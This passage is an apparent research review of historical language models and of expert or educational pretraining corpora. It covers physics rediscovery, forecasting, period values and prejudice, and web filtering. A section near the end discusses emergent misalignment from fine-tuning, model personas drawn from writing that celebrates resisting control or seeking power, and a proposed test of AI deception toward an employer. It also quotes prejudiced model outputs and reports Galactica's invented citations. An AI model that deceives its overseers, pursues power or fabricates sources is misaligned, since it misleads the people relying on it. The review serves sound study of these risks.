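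Some of the relevant physics may also have been in the corpus. Hla acknowledges in another model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, that the standard base model's data includes some text from after 1900. Version 6 and Luo and colleagues' benchmark scores for GPT-1900 both appear to be based on that model. The additional physics texts Hla used for the standard series date from as late as 1904. Max Planck proposed in 1900 that hot objects exchange energy in discrete amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. A model trained on text about this could give the right answer about blackbody radiation from memory.

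Hla later built a cleaner series of models. He started again from a base trained only on pre-1900 text, trained it for five passes on physics texts with the anachronisms filtered out, and then applied instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Results from this series would be much better evidence than results from the standard one.

Choosing the best of many checkpoints or versions can also inflate the reported score. The version 6 checkpoint has the highest evaluation score in its training run. *GPT-1900 Drafts*, Hla's list of experimental versions, includes 15 models with reinforcement learning in their names. The contradiction series goes up to version 12, and its best model is version 11, according to the version 6 card. If all twelve versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score would be about 0.08 too high on average.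 Testing the chosen model once, at the end, on a fresh set of problems would avoid this bias.

GPT-1900 may also simply be too weak to make a discovery. The base model scored 23.9% on the harder school science questions, no better than guessing. The questions' modern wording may have lowered its score, but a model this weak can write a plausible sentence about light without being able to reason from it. Its failure to discover something would therefore be weak evidence about what a larger historical model could do.

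### What would count as a discovery?

An answer that sounds modern isn't enough. Newton thought that light consisted of particles, so any decent pre-1900 corpus contains that idea. A more convincing model would use the idea to work out something that nobody had told it. In the case of the photoelectric effect, if light delivers energy in amounts of hν and an electron needs energy W to escape the metal, the fastest electrons should leave with energy

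K = hν − W

A graph of K against frequency should therefore be a straight line with the same slope for every metal. Einstein made this prediction in 1905, and experiments confirmed it about a decade later. A model that derived it from the observations available in 1900, without being rewarded for doing so, would have done much more than suggest that light comes in discrete packets.

A historical model could produce correct equations from special relativity without rediscovering the theory. Hendrik Lorentz had much of the mathematics in 1904, but he understood it in terms of an invisible medium called the aether. Einstein's advance was to discard the aether and change what the equations meant for space and time. Hla has also trained *GPT-1905* on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905, including Lorentz's theory of the electron. If the model wrote down one of Lorentz's formulas, it might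 only be repeating its training data. To show that it had rediscovered special relativity, it would have to give a reason for preferring Einstein's interpretation to Lorentz's.

This test is hard to run on modern models because their training data includes the answers. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter model was given pairs of competing explanations and had to identify the one that reinterpreted the evidence. Three pairs came from the history of science, and the researchers made up two more as controls. With the original names, the model was right 87% of the time. When the researchers replaced the names, accuracy fell to roughly chance, at 48% when the model was given statistics about how well each explanation fitted the data and 53% when it wasn't.

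The exception was relativity, which the model still got right every time. The researchers attribute this to the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which is recognisable whatever the variables are called. There were only five pairs, with twelve attempts at each, so the overall percentages are imprecise. But if a modern model can still recognise relativity after all the names are changed, the most reliable way to test whether a model can rediscover it is to use one whose training data doesn't mention it.

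Some discoveries do not begin with a contradiction like the ones in Hla's prompts. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that scientists can absorb small discrepancies by adjusting a theory, but that Planck faced a contradiction so severe that he needed a new assumption. It contrasts this with Zahavy's argument that there was no decisive experimental crisis when Einstein began work on general relativity, and that the theory grew out of him imagining what a falling observer would experience. If Zahavy is right, a model could solve Hla's problems and still fail Hassabis's test, because no single observation in the prompt would force it to give up Newton's theory.

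### Predicting the future

A historical model can also make predictions about events after its cutoff, which researchers can check immediately. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at such events as an early attempt to study this, and found that it rose most for the 1950s and 1960s. In Luo and colleagues' test, TypewriterLM's average surprise rose from 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff to 1.60 for later ones.

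A model's surprise should rise more slowly if it can predict events, but surprise also rises for reasons unrelated to prediction. A description of a 1957 satellite launch contains words that rarely appear together in a 1930 model's training data, so the model might give the sentence a low probability even if it could predict that people would reach space. The levelling off after the 1960s is just as hard to interpret. It might mean that talkie can predict some long-term trends, or only that its knowledge was no longer useful by then.

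The lists also contain only events that happened, so a model that gave every event a high probability would look like a good forecaster. A fairer test would include many events that never occurred, have the model give a probability p for each event, and use the Brier score, (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Levine and colleagues plan better tests of how forecasting improves with a model's size and declines for events further in the future.

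The evidence so far is anecdotal. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie predicted a Europe of a billion inhabitants in 2026, with steamships taking ten days between London and New York. The fastest liners were already crossing the Atlantic in about five days by 1930, so talkie's forecast was out of date when its corpus ended, probably because much of the corpus is considerably older.

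TypewriterLM mixes periods in a similar way. When Luo and colleagues asked it to define words whose meanings had changed during the nineteenth century, it defined a train as a set of carriages drawn by a locomotive, but a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses. Its definition of "matches" left out the kind that light a fire.

In an exchange with The Decoder, talkie also predicted that a second world war was unlikely because nations had had enough of war after 1918, but that a spark could still set Europe alight. Many people in 1930 would have agreed. The 13-billion-parameter talkie had picked up some facts about the Second World War through leakage, but it evidently didn't use them here. If it had predicted the war, nobody could have told whether the prediction came from foresight or leaked facts.

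Economists want to test whether a language model could have predicted share prices from the news, but an ordinary model's training data may already show which companies did well. Luo and colleagues call this lookahead bias, and cite recent work by He, Yan, Kelly and their respective colleagues that tries to prevent it. Those researchers trained families of models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, using about 100 billion tokens per year. The largest models have 4 billion parameters. An earlier series by Sarkar, based on newspapers, has cutoffs between 1900 and 1963, but its models have only 110 million parameters.

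A series like this can separate the effect of time from other differences between corpora. Researchers could give the same questions about 2020 to models with cutoffs in 2005, 2010 and 2015 to see how forecasts get worse with distance. Unlike talkie and its twin, all three would have learned from text that was digital from the start and written in much the same English. Longpre and colleagues made a similar comparison with four web models, but they measured performance on news and other tasks instead of forecasts. The newer series cover at most 24 years, so researchers can use them to test predictions about the next recession or election, but not to test whether a model could anticipate changes as large as those between 1900 and today.

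## What values and manner does a historical model have?

A model trained only on old books, newspapers and court reports has probably picked up some of the opinions in them. Some of the evidence on talkie's moral views comes from a study of people. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in the United States and Britain talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern model from OpenAI, and then guessed how the model would complete four sentences, including the reason it would give. One sentence was about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can already support the household.

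The four sentences came from a pool of 12 about married women's work, women in high political office, contraception, abortion, premarital sex, same-sex relations, gay teachers, interracial marriage, the death penalty, euthanasia, spanking and police permits for guns. Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the 12. Talkie called the death penalty justifiable because murder is "so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished". It also defended spanking, and it called interracial marriage unsuccessful because racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage".

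Yakura and colleagues tested whether this would change what people believe about the past. People tend to think that earlier generations were kinder and more honest, although decades of surveys suggest that morality has stayed about the same. Participants rated how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Talkie: before | Talkie: after | GPT-5.5: before | GPT-5.5: after |
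|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Rating of people today minus that rating | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |
| Participants who thought people value morality less today | 61% | 41% | 54% | 50% |

Talking to talkie lowered people's opinion of the past without changing their opinion of the present. But only the people who talked to talkie knew their model was historical, which may have affected their answers. The sentences were mostly about sex, women, race and punishment, whereas the ratings were about kindness and honesty. Yakura and colleagues measured the effect within minutes, so nobody knows how long it lasts.

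### Why the verdicts aren't a survey of talkie's values

The 12 verdicts make talkie look consistently old-fashioned, but the researchers chose both the questions and the answers for a guessing game.

Eight of the sentences came from old Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Yakura and colleagues found candidates in the General Social Survey by ranking its questions by how much public opinion had changed and keeping the top one in each subject. Models from 1930 and today are likely to give different answers to such questions. They might give similar answers about theft or cruelty to children, but the pool didn't include those topics.

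The researchers then sampled 25 completions of each sentence from each model, added the model's most likely completion, and picked one to use. It had to be coherent and give a reason that didn't just repeat the verdict. Among the completions that met those requirements, they preferred ones that matched the majority verdict, made sense to a modern reader and were possible to guess. A selected completion therefore doesn't show whether talkie took that side 13 times out of 25 or every time. On spanking and euthanasia, the samples fell on both sides, so talkie's defence of spanking is only one of the positions it took.

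In 94 of 300 initial samples, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers made it choose between two options. The paper describes talkie in one place as having no instruction tuning and in another as instruction-tuned, so it is unclear which version produced the completions. The difference matters because the chat version had already picked up some modern habits from its AI judge.

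Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's verdicts on the eight sentences based on Gallup polls with the original poll results. The verdicts matched majority opinion on five. Random guessing would match at least five of eight 36% of the time, and all the polls were taken after talkie's cutoff, so this is very weak evidence either way.

The full set of samples would be more informative than the selected ones, and researchers could use it to report how often talkie took each side. They could also ask each question in several wordings, as Ceron and colleagues did with modern models, and give the same questions to talkie's modern twin, which Yakura and colleagues recommend as a closer comparison for future experiments.

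In the free conversations, participants often pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but contradicted this when it judged particular groups. Many nineteenth-century writers did the same. This observation deserves a proper test. A questionnaire would have missed the contradiction if its only question was whether all people are equal.

### Prejudice in the Polish models

Kocur tested for prejudice without choosing the topic in advance. He took openings from held-out documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group, and had the largest Polish model generate 2,577 continuations. Such a group appeared in 320 of them (12.4%).

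Kocur wrote down what would count as prejudice, then read 32 of the 320 in random order and judged three prejudiced. If the same proportion held for the rest of the 320, about 1.2% of all continuations would be prejudiced, but with so few read, the true figure could easily be from 0.4% to 3%.

He also had five modern language models judge an earlier version of the same set. The share of texts they called prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%, although all five had a written definition. Clarifying the definition made them less likely to call a text unclear, but barely changed how much prejudice they found. Researchers who use a single AI judge to measure prejudice in a historical model could therefore get very different results depending on which judge they pick.

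Prejudice was easier to find with a leading prompt. Kocur gave two of the models the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a standard phrase in the press of the time. The smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. The larger one wrote what looked like a population study, with invented figures that contradicted each other. These are single samples, and much of the result is due to the prompt. Writers who used that phrase often thought of Jews as a problem, so a model that predicts text well should write as they did. When the prompt was an ordinary news opening ("We are informed from Warsaw that"), the larger model reported a birth.

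Kocur doesn't report the same screening for a modern Polish model, so we can't tell from his figures how much of the prejudice comes from the age of the corpus. The models he screened only continue documents, and a chat version might express such views more or less often, depending on its post-training. He argues that removing the prejudice would make the models less useful to historians, but recommends that nobody offer them to the public as a chatbot without a filter and a clear explanation of what they are.

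### Whose past is it?

Some psychologists hope that historical models could stand in for people they can no longer interview. In a 2024 opinion piece quoted in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, Michael Varnum and colleagues suggested that answers from such "faux individuals" could reflect the psychology of past societies.

However, most people in past societies published nothing. Those who did were literate and mostly men, and somebody had to think their work worth printing and then worth keeping. Underwood and colleagues say that their own benchmark, *Chronologic*, relies disproportionately on elite experience. They added more women authors, a memoir by a man who had been enslaved, and books printed in English in cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. They could do this by hand because the benchmark is based on only 187 texts, but a corpus of billions of tokens is too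 large to balance that way.

Varnum told Scientific American that researchers could fine-tune the models or weight their responses to account for this bias, though he expected it to be difficult. Pollsters weight their results in a similar way. Suppose women wrote 10% of a corpus but made up half of the population, and that 60% of the women in the corpus and 20% of the men supported some reform. The unweighted figure for support is

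0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 20% = 24%

and the weighted figure is

0.50 × 60% + 0.50 × 20% = 40%

The second figure is better only if women who published held roughly the same views as women who didn't. A woman who got a book printed in 1850 was unusually well educated and probably richer than most. Neither weighting nor prompting can recover the views of people who left no writing. A model might still learn something about farm labourers from what their employers, doctors and clergymen wrote, but it would be learning those writers' opinions of them.

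Weighting a language model's answers is also harder than weighting a poll's, because the answers don't come from individual people with known characteristics. The researcher would have to prompt the model to answer as a woman, then as a man, and trust that it can distinguish the two. Underwood and colleagues warn that a model may blur the differences between groups in compressing so many documents. They also cite work by Poibeau questioning whether a model of texts is a model of the minds that produced them. A Victorian's letter to *The Times* about drunkenness, for example, may not reflect how the writer thought or behaved in private.

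Varnum suggested checking the models against other historical records. This seems more promising than weighting alone, since wills, wage records, court verdicts and election results cover many people who never wrote for publication. But these are records of what people did, so they can't confirm most of a model's output about how people felt.

Even people who published rarely shared one view. One question in *Chronologic* is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The right answer comes from a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist, who wrote that Indians had introduced it themselves before Macaulay got involved. One of the wrong answers comes from a British colonial commission of 1882, which gave Macaulay the credit. Both are authentic and could be in talkie's corpus. If someone asks talkie the question without saying whose view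 they want, they will probably get whichever answer appeared more often in the libraries that supplied the books.

The name talkie-1930 can mislead in a similar way. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out that 1930 is only the latest date of the model's training texts. Someone who asks the model about divorce may get the view of a 1925 magazine or an 1840 sermon.

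### Asking a modern model instead

Building a historical model takes a lot of work, which may be unnecessary if a modern model can imitate the period well enough. Underwood and colleagues had historical and modern models write answers in the voice of a particular source, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, and scored the answers in several ways.

Two small networks scored the style, one trained to estimate when a passage was written and the other to tell real historical prose from text written by language models. Both scores compare a model's answers with real passages of the same date and length, and a score of 100 means the answers were indistinguishable from the real passages. The first column of the table covers tasks such as writing a short passage or a line of dialogue. Another model scored how well the content of these answers fitted the source, and real historical answers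 average about 90 on that scale.

| Model | Content of written passages | Fit to the date | Average error in years | Resemblance to human prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 12.6 | 54.4 | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| talkie-1930, chat version | 32.9 | 87.7 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 44.0 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 53.8 | 98.9 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
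| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 94.2 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 99.3 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

A positive error means the writing sounded too recent. In 2024, a leading modern model asked to write like a Victorian missed by almost 80 years on average, and talkie came far closer. The newest models match a requested date more closely than talkie does and do much better on content. Training on text from before 1931 didn't teach talkie to separate the 1840s from the 1910s. Underwood and colleagues suggest talkie sounds too modern because publishers printed more books towards the end of the period.

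The last column is more surprising, because Talkie's prose was still fairly easy to distinguish from real historical writing even though its corpus contains almost no modern text. The AI judge used in post-training can't be the main reason, because the base version scored about the same. Perhaps all text sampled from language models shares some statistical traits, whatever the models were trained on. If so, fine-tuning can remove many of them, since the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 88.4. But that fine-tuning also lowered the model's score for filling in missing text from 65.6 to 38.9.

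GPT-5.4 used the details of each source. When Underwood and colleagues attached the wrong sources to the questions, its score for written passages fell by 14 points.

Even so, the modern models tended to exaggerate. Underwood and colleagues found "thee" and "thou" in dialogue where nobody would have used them, and female characters who were too pious. The piety is a bigger problem than the pronouns for anyone studying values, because they could mistake it for evidence that Victorian women were all devout. A modern model has learned from nineteenth-century novels, but also from films, jokes and school essays about the period, and its portrayal of Victorians may draw more on these than on the novels.

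Kocur's spelling test shows a similar difference with much less room for interpretation. He counted how often each model used the modern ending "-cja" instead of the older "-cya" when continuing period text.

| Condition | Largest Polish historical model | Bielik (modern) | papuGaPT2 (modern) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 27% | 96% | 99% |
| Heading that asks for 1905 spelling | Not reported | 97% | 98% |
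| Four old passages as examples | 3% | 45% | 77% |

Real text from the corpus had the modern form 33% of the time, so the historical model had learned roughly the right mixture without any instructions. A heading had no real effect on the modern models, and examples helped only partly. Both modern models are base models that don't follow instructions, and the larger one, Bielik, has only about 1.6 billion parameters. Given the progress reported in *Chronologic*, a current commercial model would probably do much better.

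Modern spelling is easier to keep out of a model's output than knowledge of later events. The economic historians who made Ranke-4B argue in Broadstreet's *History LLMs* that a modern model can't forget those events because they are already part of its parameters. Yakura and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which telling models to ignore everything after a certain date was especially unreliable when the later knowledge was only indirectly related to the question. A model prompted to write as if it were 1913 may avoid mentioning the First World War and still describe European diplomacy as though it was about to fail.

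### What old bird names can do

Fine-tuning can affect a modern model more deeply than a prompt, and it may take surprisingly little data. In the bird-name experiment by Betley and colleagues, each training example contained only a request for a bird's name and an obsolete nineteenth-century answer. Evans said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that his team had found the effect by accident.

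The trained model named the electric telegraph as a recent invention and sometimes wrote in an old-fashioned style. It also expressed more essentialist beliefs about gender, treating differences between men and women as part of their nature. None of this was in the training examples. A developer who wanted only old-fashioned vocabulary would also have got the social views.

A related experiment used data associated with one person instead of a period. The researchers fine-tuned a model on about 90 harmless facts about Hitler's life and tastes, such as his liking for Wagner. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data. The method also worked with US presidents, including the earliest ones. This suggests that a modern model already has fairly detailed representations of many historical speakers, and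 that fine-tuning can make one of them the default.

Fine-tuning a model this way to get a nineteenth-century assistant would take much less work than collecting billions of tokens of old text. But Evans cautioned that the bird-name effect isn't fully reliable and appears in only some models. The fine-tuned model also keeps its modern knowledge, even if it stops mentioning it.

It is also hard to tell where a bird-name model got its views. If it says that women belong at home, it may have learned this from nineteenth-century authors or from later descriptions of them. A historical model can only have learned it from the nineteenth-century authors, unless later text leaked into its training data. Researchers could compare the probabilities that both models assign to passages from period conduct books and to equally long passages with different advice. Underwood and colleagues suggest using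 historical models similarly, to trace how the probability of a piece of advice changes with the date, country or type of book. They don't think any model they tested is accurate enough for this yet.

A prompted modern model may already be the better choice for a museum exhibit or a game. But a study of what people believed in 1850 needs a model whose opinions don't come from 1950, even if that model writes worse prose.

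### A model with no modern writing about AI

A historical corpus also leaves out nearly everything people have written about AI, including text about badly behaved AI, which Tice and colleagues found can affect how a model behaves. This may not make the model safer, because pre-1900 writing also includes dangerous artificial beings. In *Frankenstein* (1818), a creature turns to murder after his maker abandons him. Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines were evolving and would one day rule over people, and he recommended destroying them all. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that banned its machines for this reason.

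These works must be a tiny part of any large historical corpus, whereas a modern one contains a lot of writing about AI. But a corpus that runs to 1930 can include *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", in which artificial workers wipe out humanity. Talkie is therefore not a clean example of a model that has never encountered the idea of a robot uprising.

On the persona account, a historical model that has to answer requests would imitate the speakers in its corpus who seem closest to an assistant. If told that it is an AI assistant, it might respond as a clerk, a governess or a household servant would. Kocur's largest model made a similar substitution with unfamiliar facts. When he prompted it with the start of a sentence about Poland joining the European Union, it gave the year as 1669 and described a union between royal houses.

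Servants appear often in old books. Household manuals and sermons praise obedience and discretion, while court reports describe servants who stole from their employers. In comedies such as *The Marriage of Figaro*, the audience sides with the servant as he deceives his master. The corpus would also contain defences of slavery, along with Frederick Douglass's account of escaping from it. Some of the best writing in such a corpus describes people who were right to resist control, which matters to developers who want an assistant that never does. The books also celebrate conquerors, so a model could learn to admire the pursuit of power even if the corpus contained no stories about machines.

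Post-training would probably decide which of these speakers becomes the default. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals and encyclopedias to post-train talkie, which may have made it more like an adviser or a reference book than a servant. Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's answers to words from historical documents, so its default speaker may depend on who wrote those documents.

The experiments by Yakura and colleagues, Kocur, and Underwood and colleagues didn't test whether a historical model deceives people, seeks power or has a stable idea of what it is. *Chronologic* comes closest, with 62 questions on whether a model will admit it can't know something, but its published scores combine these with other questions about knowledge.

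A proper test would need a historical model and its modern twin, both with the same post-training on period conversations. Researchers would give them situations that make sense in 1890, such as a bookkeeper who finds his own mistake the day before an audit. In half of them, the bookkeeper would be a man. In the other half, it would be a "reasoning engine" owned by the firm, with everything else unchanged. If D is the share of answers that deceive the employer, the quantity of interest is

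(D_twin, engine − D_twin, man) − (D_historical, engine − D_historical, man)

The first bracket measures how much more the twin deceives when it plays a machine than when it plays a man, and the second measures the same difference for the historical model. Subtracting the second from the first removes any general difference in honesty between old and new text. Suppose the twin deceived the employer in 30% of cases as an engine and 20% as a man, while the historical model did so in 26% as an engine and 25% as a man. The result would be 10 − 1 = 9 percentage points, which would suggest that modern writing about machines makes a model less honest when it plays one.

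A weak model could produce the same pattern just because it doesn't understand the situation. It would then answer almost at random in both versions, and its bracket would be close to zero. The researchers would first have to check that the historical model can tell which answer is honest. It would also help if they had the models write the letter to the employer and counted the false statements in it, because Baines and colleagues' clerk model kept endorsing its charter in conversation after it had stopped following it.

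A simpler test would be to ask the models to describe themselves. Researchers could ask "What are you?" in many wordings, before and after explaining what a language model is, and see whether the historical model's answer stays the same from one conversation to the next.

The last step would be to train one copy of the historical model further on documents about loyal machines, and another on documents about treacherous ones. A pre-1900 model would have been trained on very little text about AI, so the researchers could add the documents gradually and see how much text it takes before the engine behaves differently from the man.

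## What does expert and educational text do for ability?

Nobody seems to have trained a general-purpose model on expert writing alone. Developers have trained one model mostly on scientific papers and others on openly licensed collections. They have also filtered the web for educational pages and had language models write textbooks. These projects offer some evidence about what an expert-only corpus would do, but each changed more than the writers' expertise. A corpus of scientific papers, for example, is also much smaller than the web, covers different subjects and contains hardly any conversation.

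### A model trained on science

The closest attempt at training a model only on expert text is Galactica, which Meta released in November 2022. Its corpus had 106 billion tokens, more than four fifths of them from scientific papers. Most of the rest was code, reference works and scientific databases, and about 1% of the corpus came from ordinary web pages. Meta trained the largest version, with 120 billion parameters, on slightly more than four passes over this corpus.

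Galactica was good at technical recall. When asked for a specific equation, it gave the right one 68.2% of the time, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3. It also beat two larger open models, OPT and BLOOM, on a broad collection of general tests, which is some evidence in favour of a small scientific corpus. But both of those models were weak for their size, and Meta had mixed practice questions into Galactica's pretraining data, which probably raised its test scores.

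Meta's researchers had also marked every citation in the corpus and written out the cited paper's title and author, so that Galactica could learn to suggest references. Users got Galactica to write an encyclopedia article about the history of bears in space, and found that it cited papers that didn't exist, sometimes under the names of real researchers. Scientists objected that people could mistake such text for real research, and Meta took the public demo down after three days.

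The training method makes this kind of error likely. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each word of a ten-word title right, it will get the whole title right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and most of its wrong titles will look just as plausible. Published papers also contain almost no examples of an author looking for a source and failing to find one. Authors checked their references against a library, but the corpus contains only the finished lists, so the model learned what a reference looks like without learning to check it.

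Models trained on general web text also invent references, so the scientific corpus wasn't the only cause. But the corpus may have made Galactica's errors harder to notice, because the model wrote them in the style of a journal article.

### A library of licensed text

*The Common Pile* is a broader collection, with 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. Its sources include old books, research papers, patents and government documents, but also code and forum posts. Two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, were trained on a filtered version, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports that they performed comparably to models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text.

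This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a model without copying the whole web. It is weaker evidence about expertise, because a licence depends on what authors permit, not on how much they know. The Common Pile can include a hobbyist's forum answer but not most modern textbooks. The comparison also holds the number of tokens equal, and developers of leading models use far more. At about four bytes per token, the corpus's 8 terabytes is roughly 2 trillion tokens, so training on as many tokens as Olmo 3 did would take nearly three passes through it.

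### Filtering the web for lessons

Most developers looking for better text filter the web instead. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they made a widely used educational filter. They began with FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from which they had already removed spam, broken pages and many duplicates.

A language model, Llama 3 70B, scored 460,000 of these pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Having it score every page would have cost far too much, so the researchers trained a small classifier to predict its scores. An existing network turned each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. The classifier then multiplied each number by a weight and added up the results:

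predicted score = w · e + b

Here e is the embedding, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The researchers trained the classifier on 410,000 of the scored pages and used the other 50,000 to check the result. They then ran it on all of FineWeb and discarded pages that scored below 3. The remaining corpus, FineWeb-Edu, had 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

Penedo and colleagues tested whether this helped by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Filtering raised the score on ARC, the school science questions, from 46% to 57%. It also raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, from 33% to 37%. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the margin over chance grew by half, from 8 points to 12.

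The gains were uneven. The researchers chose 3 as the threshold because it gave the best compromise between performance on knowledge questions and on common-sense tests such as HellaSwag. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, while the one trained on unfiltered FineWeb was better at predicting Reddit, Twitter and the web in general.

Later work soon improved on this filter. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared many ways of selecting text while keeping the training recipe the same. (This is not the Li team that added 4chan posts to a corpus.) The researchers started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After basic cleaning and removing duplicates, they used a very simple classifier to keep the top 10% of documents, which left 3.8 trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters trained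 on 280 billion of these tokens scored 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 37.3% for one trained on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu.

The team also trained a model on 2.6 trillion tokens, with code and mathematics added. It scored 64% on MMLU, 2 points below Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computation to train.

In 2025, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues improved on earlier filters by selecting pages that resembled the practice questions of ten benchmarks (*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*). Their models needed only 35% to 55% as much computation to match the earlier filters' results on those benchmarks. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that another filter beat random selection on eight tasks, using Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens. This filter also beat the FineWeb-Edu method, but the two used different language models to score pages, so the comparison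 is inconclusive.

### Does a good page look like an expert's?

None of these filters selects for expert writing. Penedo and colleagues told Llama 3 to focus on primary and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers on arXiv. They wanted pages that teach, which experts often don't write when their readers are other experts.

The classifier in *DataComp-LM* learned to distinguish good examples from a random sample of web text, and its good examples were even less scholarly. They were mostly machine-written instructions and answers, along with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Models trained on the pages it chose scored 41.0 on a set of 22 tests, where 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score. The score was 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia, and 37.5 when they were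 a mixture of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, research papers, code and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. This raised the score by 2.2 points when the rest of the text came from the loosely filtered C4, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the rest came from their own best filter. The models were small, and the team says it couldn't explore variation between training runs, so the fall might be chance. Still, the reputable sources added little that the filtered web text lacked.

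Mizrahi and colleagues tested the idea more directly. For each of several sources, they selected the 10% of a web corpus most similar to it and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens of that selection. The table shows each model's average score on ten benchmarks.

| Pages selected for similarity to | Average score |
|---|---|
| GitHub (code) | 52.3 |
| arXiv (research papers) | 52.6 |
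| Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| Nothing (no selection) | 56.0 |
| Stack Exchange | 56.3 |
| Simple explanations and machine-written instructions | 60.2 |
| Generated mathematics exercises | 60.4 |
| 39 other benchmarks | 60.9 |

Choosing pages that resembled research papers made the model worse than choosing at random. This result probably depends largely on the benchmarks, which cover school science, trivia and common sense. The same model might have done better on a test of reading research papers. The pages only resembled arXiv, so this isn't quite a test of training on arXiv itself.

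In a larger experiment in the same study, selecting pages for the ten benchmarks gave the best average on those benchmarks, at 66.5 against 64.8 for the DataComp filter. On the 39 other benchmarks, it averaged 44.2 against the DataComp filter's 46.3. Filters tuned on a few benchmarks may therefore look better than they are.

### What a filter really selects

A filter that improves a model doesn't necessarily make the corpus more like the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain why. An ideal classifier gives a page x the score

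s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding that page in the good set and in the general web. Imagine one kind of page that makes up 4% of the good set and 2% of the web, and another that makes up 1% of the good set and 0.1% of the web. The first kind scores 0.67 and the second 0.91. The classifier prefers the second, although it is much less typical of the good set, because it is so rare on the ordinary web.

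In experiments with small models, stricter filtering usually improved scores on school science questions. But with most of the good sets tested, it eventually made the model worse at predicting the good set as a whole. The model improved only on the part that looked least like ordinary web text. The researchers think this part is better for training because ordinary web text contains so much rubbish.

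Nait Saada and colleagues then tested whether training on filtered text could beat training on the good set itself. To make a good set large enough to train on, they built one from the 20% of web text most like a collection of machine-written answers. They trained a second classifier to recognise this set and kept the 1% of web text it scored highest. The model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for the model trained on the good set.

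Both sets were filtered web text, so the experiment may mostly show that a strict filter beat a looser one, although their abstract presents this as a surprising result about high-quality text. It doesn't show whether filtered web pages would beat textbooks. Their advice is still plausible. They recommend using small collections of excellent text to guide a filter, because such collections are usually too uniform to train on.

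### One pass or ten

Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of text and enough computing power to train on that many. A filter that keeps 10% of the text leaves 1 trillion tokens, so the developer would have to train on the same text ten times to use all the computing power. Repetition starts to lose much of its value after about four passes. If the developer had only enough computing power to train on 1 trillion tokens, the same filter would require no repetition.

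The table applies this to real corpora. The shorter run matches Olmo 3's pretraining, and the longer one is typical of leading open models according to Mizrahi and colleagues.

| Corpus | Distinct tokens | Passes for 5.5 trillion tokens | Passes for 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 0.4 | 1 |
| DataComp's filtered corpus | 3.8 trillion | 1.4 | 4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 4 | 12 |
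| Top 10% of Nemotron-CC | 0.63 trillion | 9 | 24 |
| Galactica's corpus | 0.106 trillion | 52 | 142 |

Nemotron-CC, a web corpus, already includes 1.9 trillion tokens of text rephrased by language models. Galactica's corpus contained 48 million papers, so a modern training run on scientific text alone would have to repeat even a very large library dozens of times.

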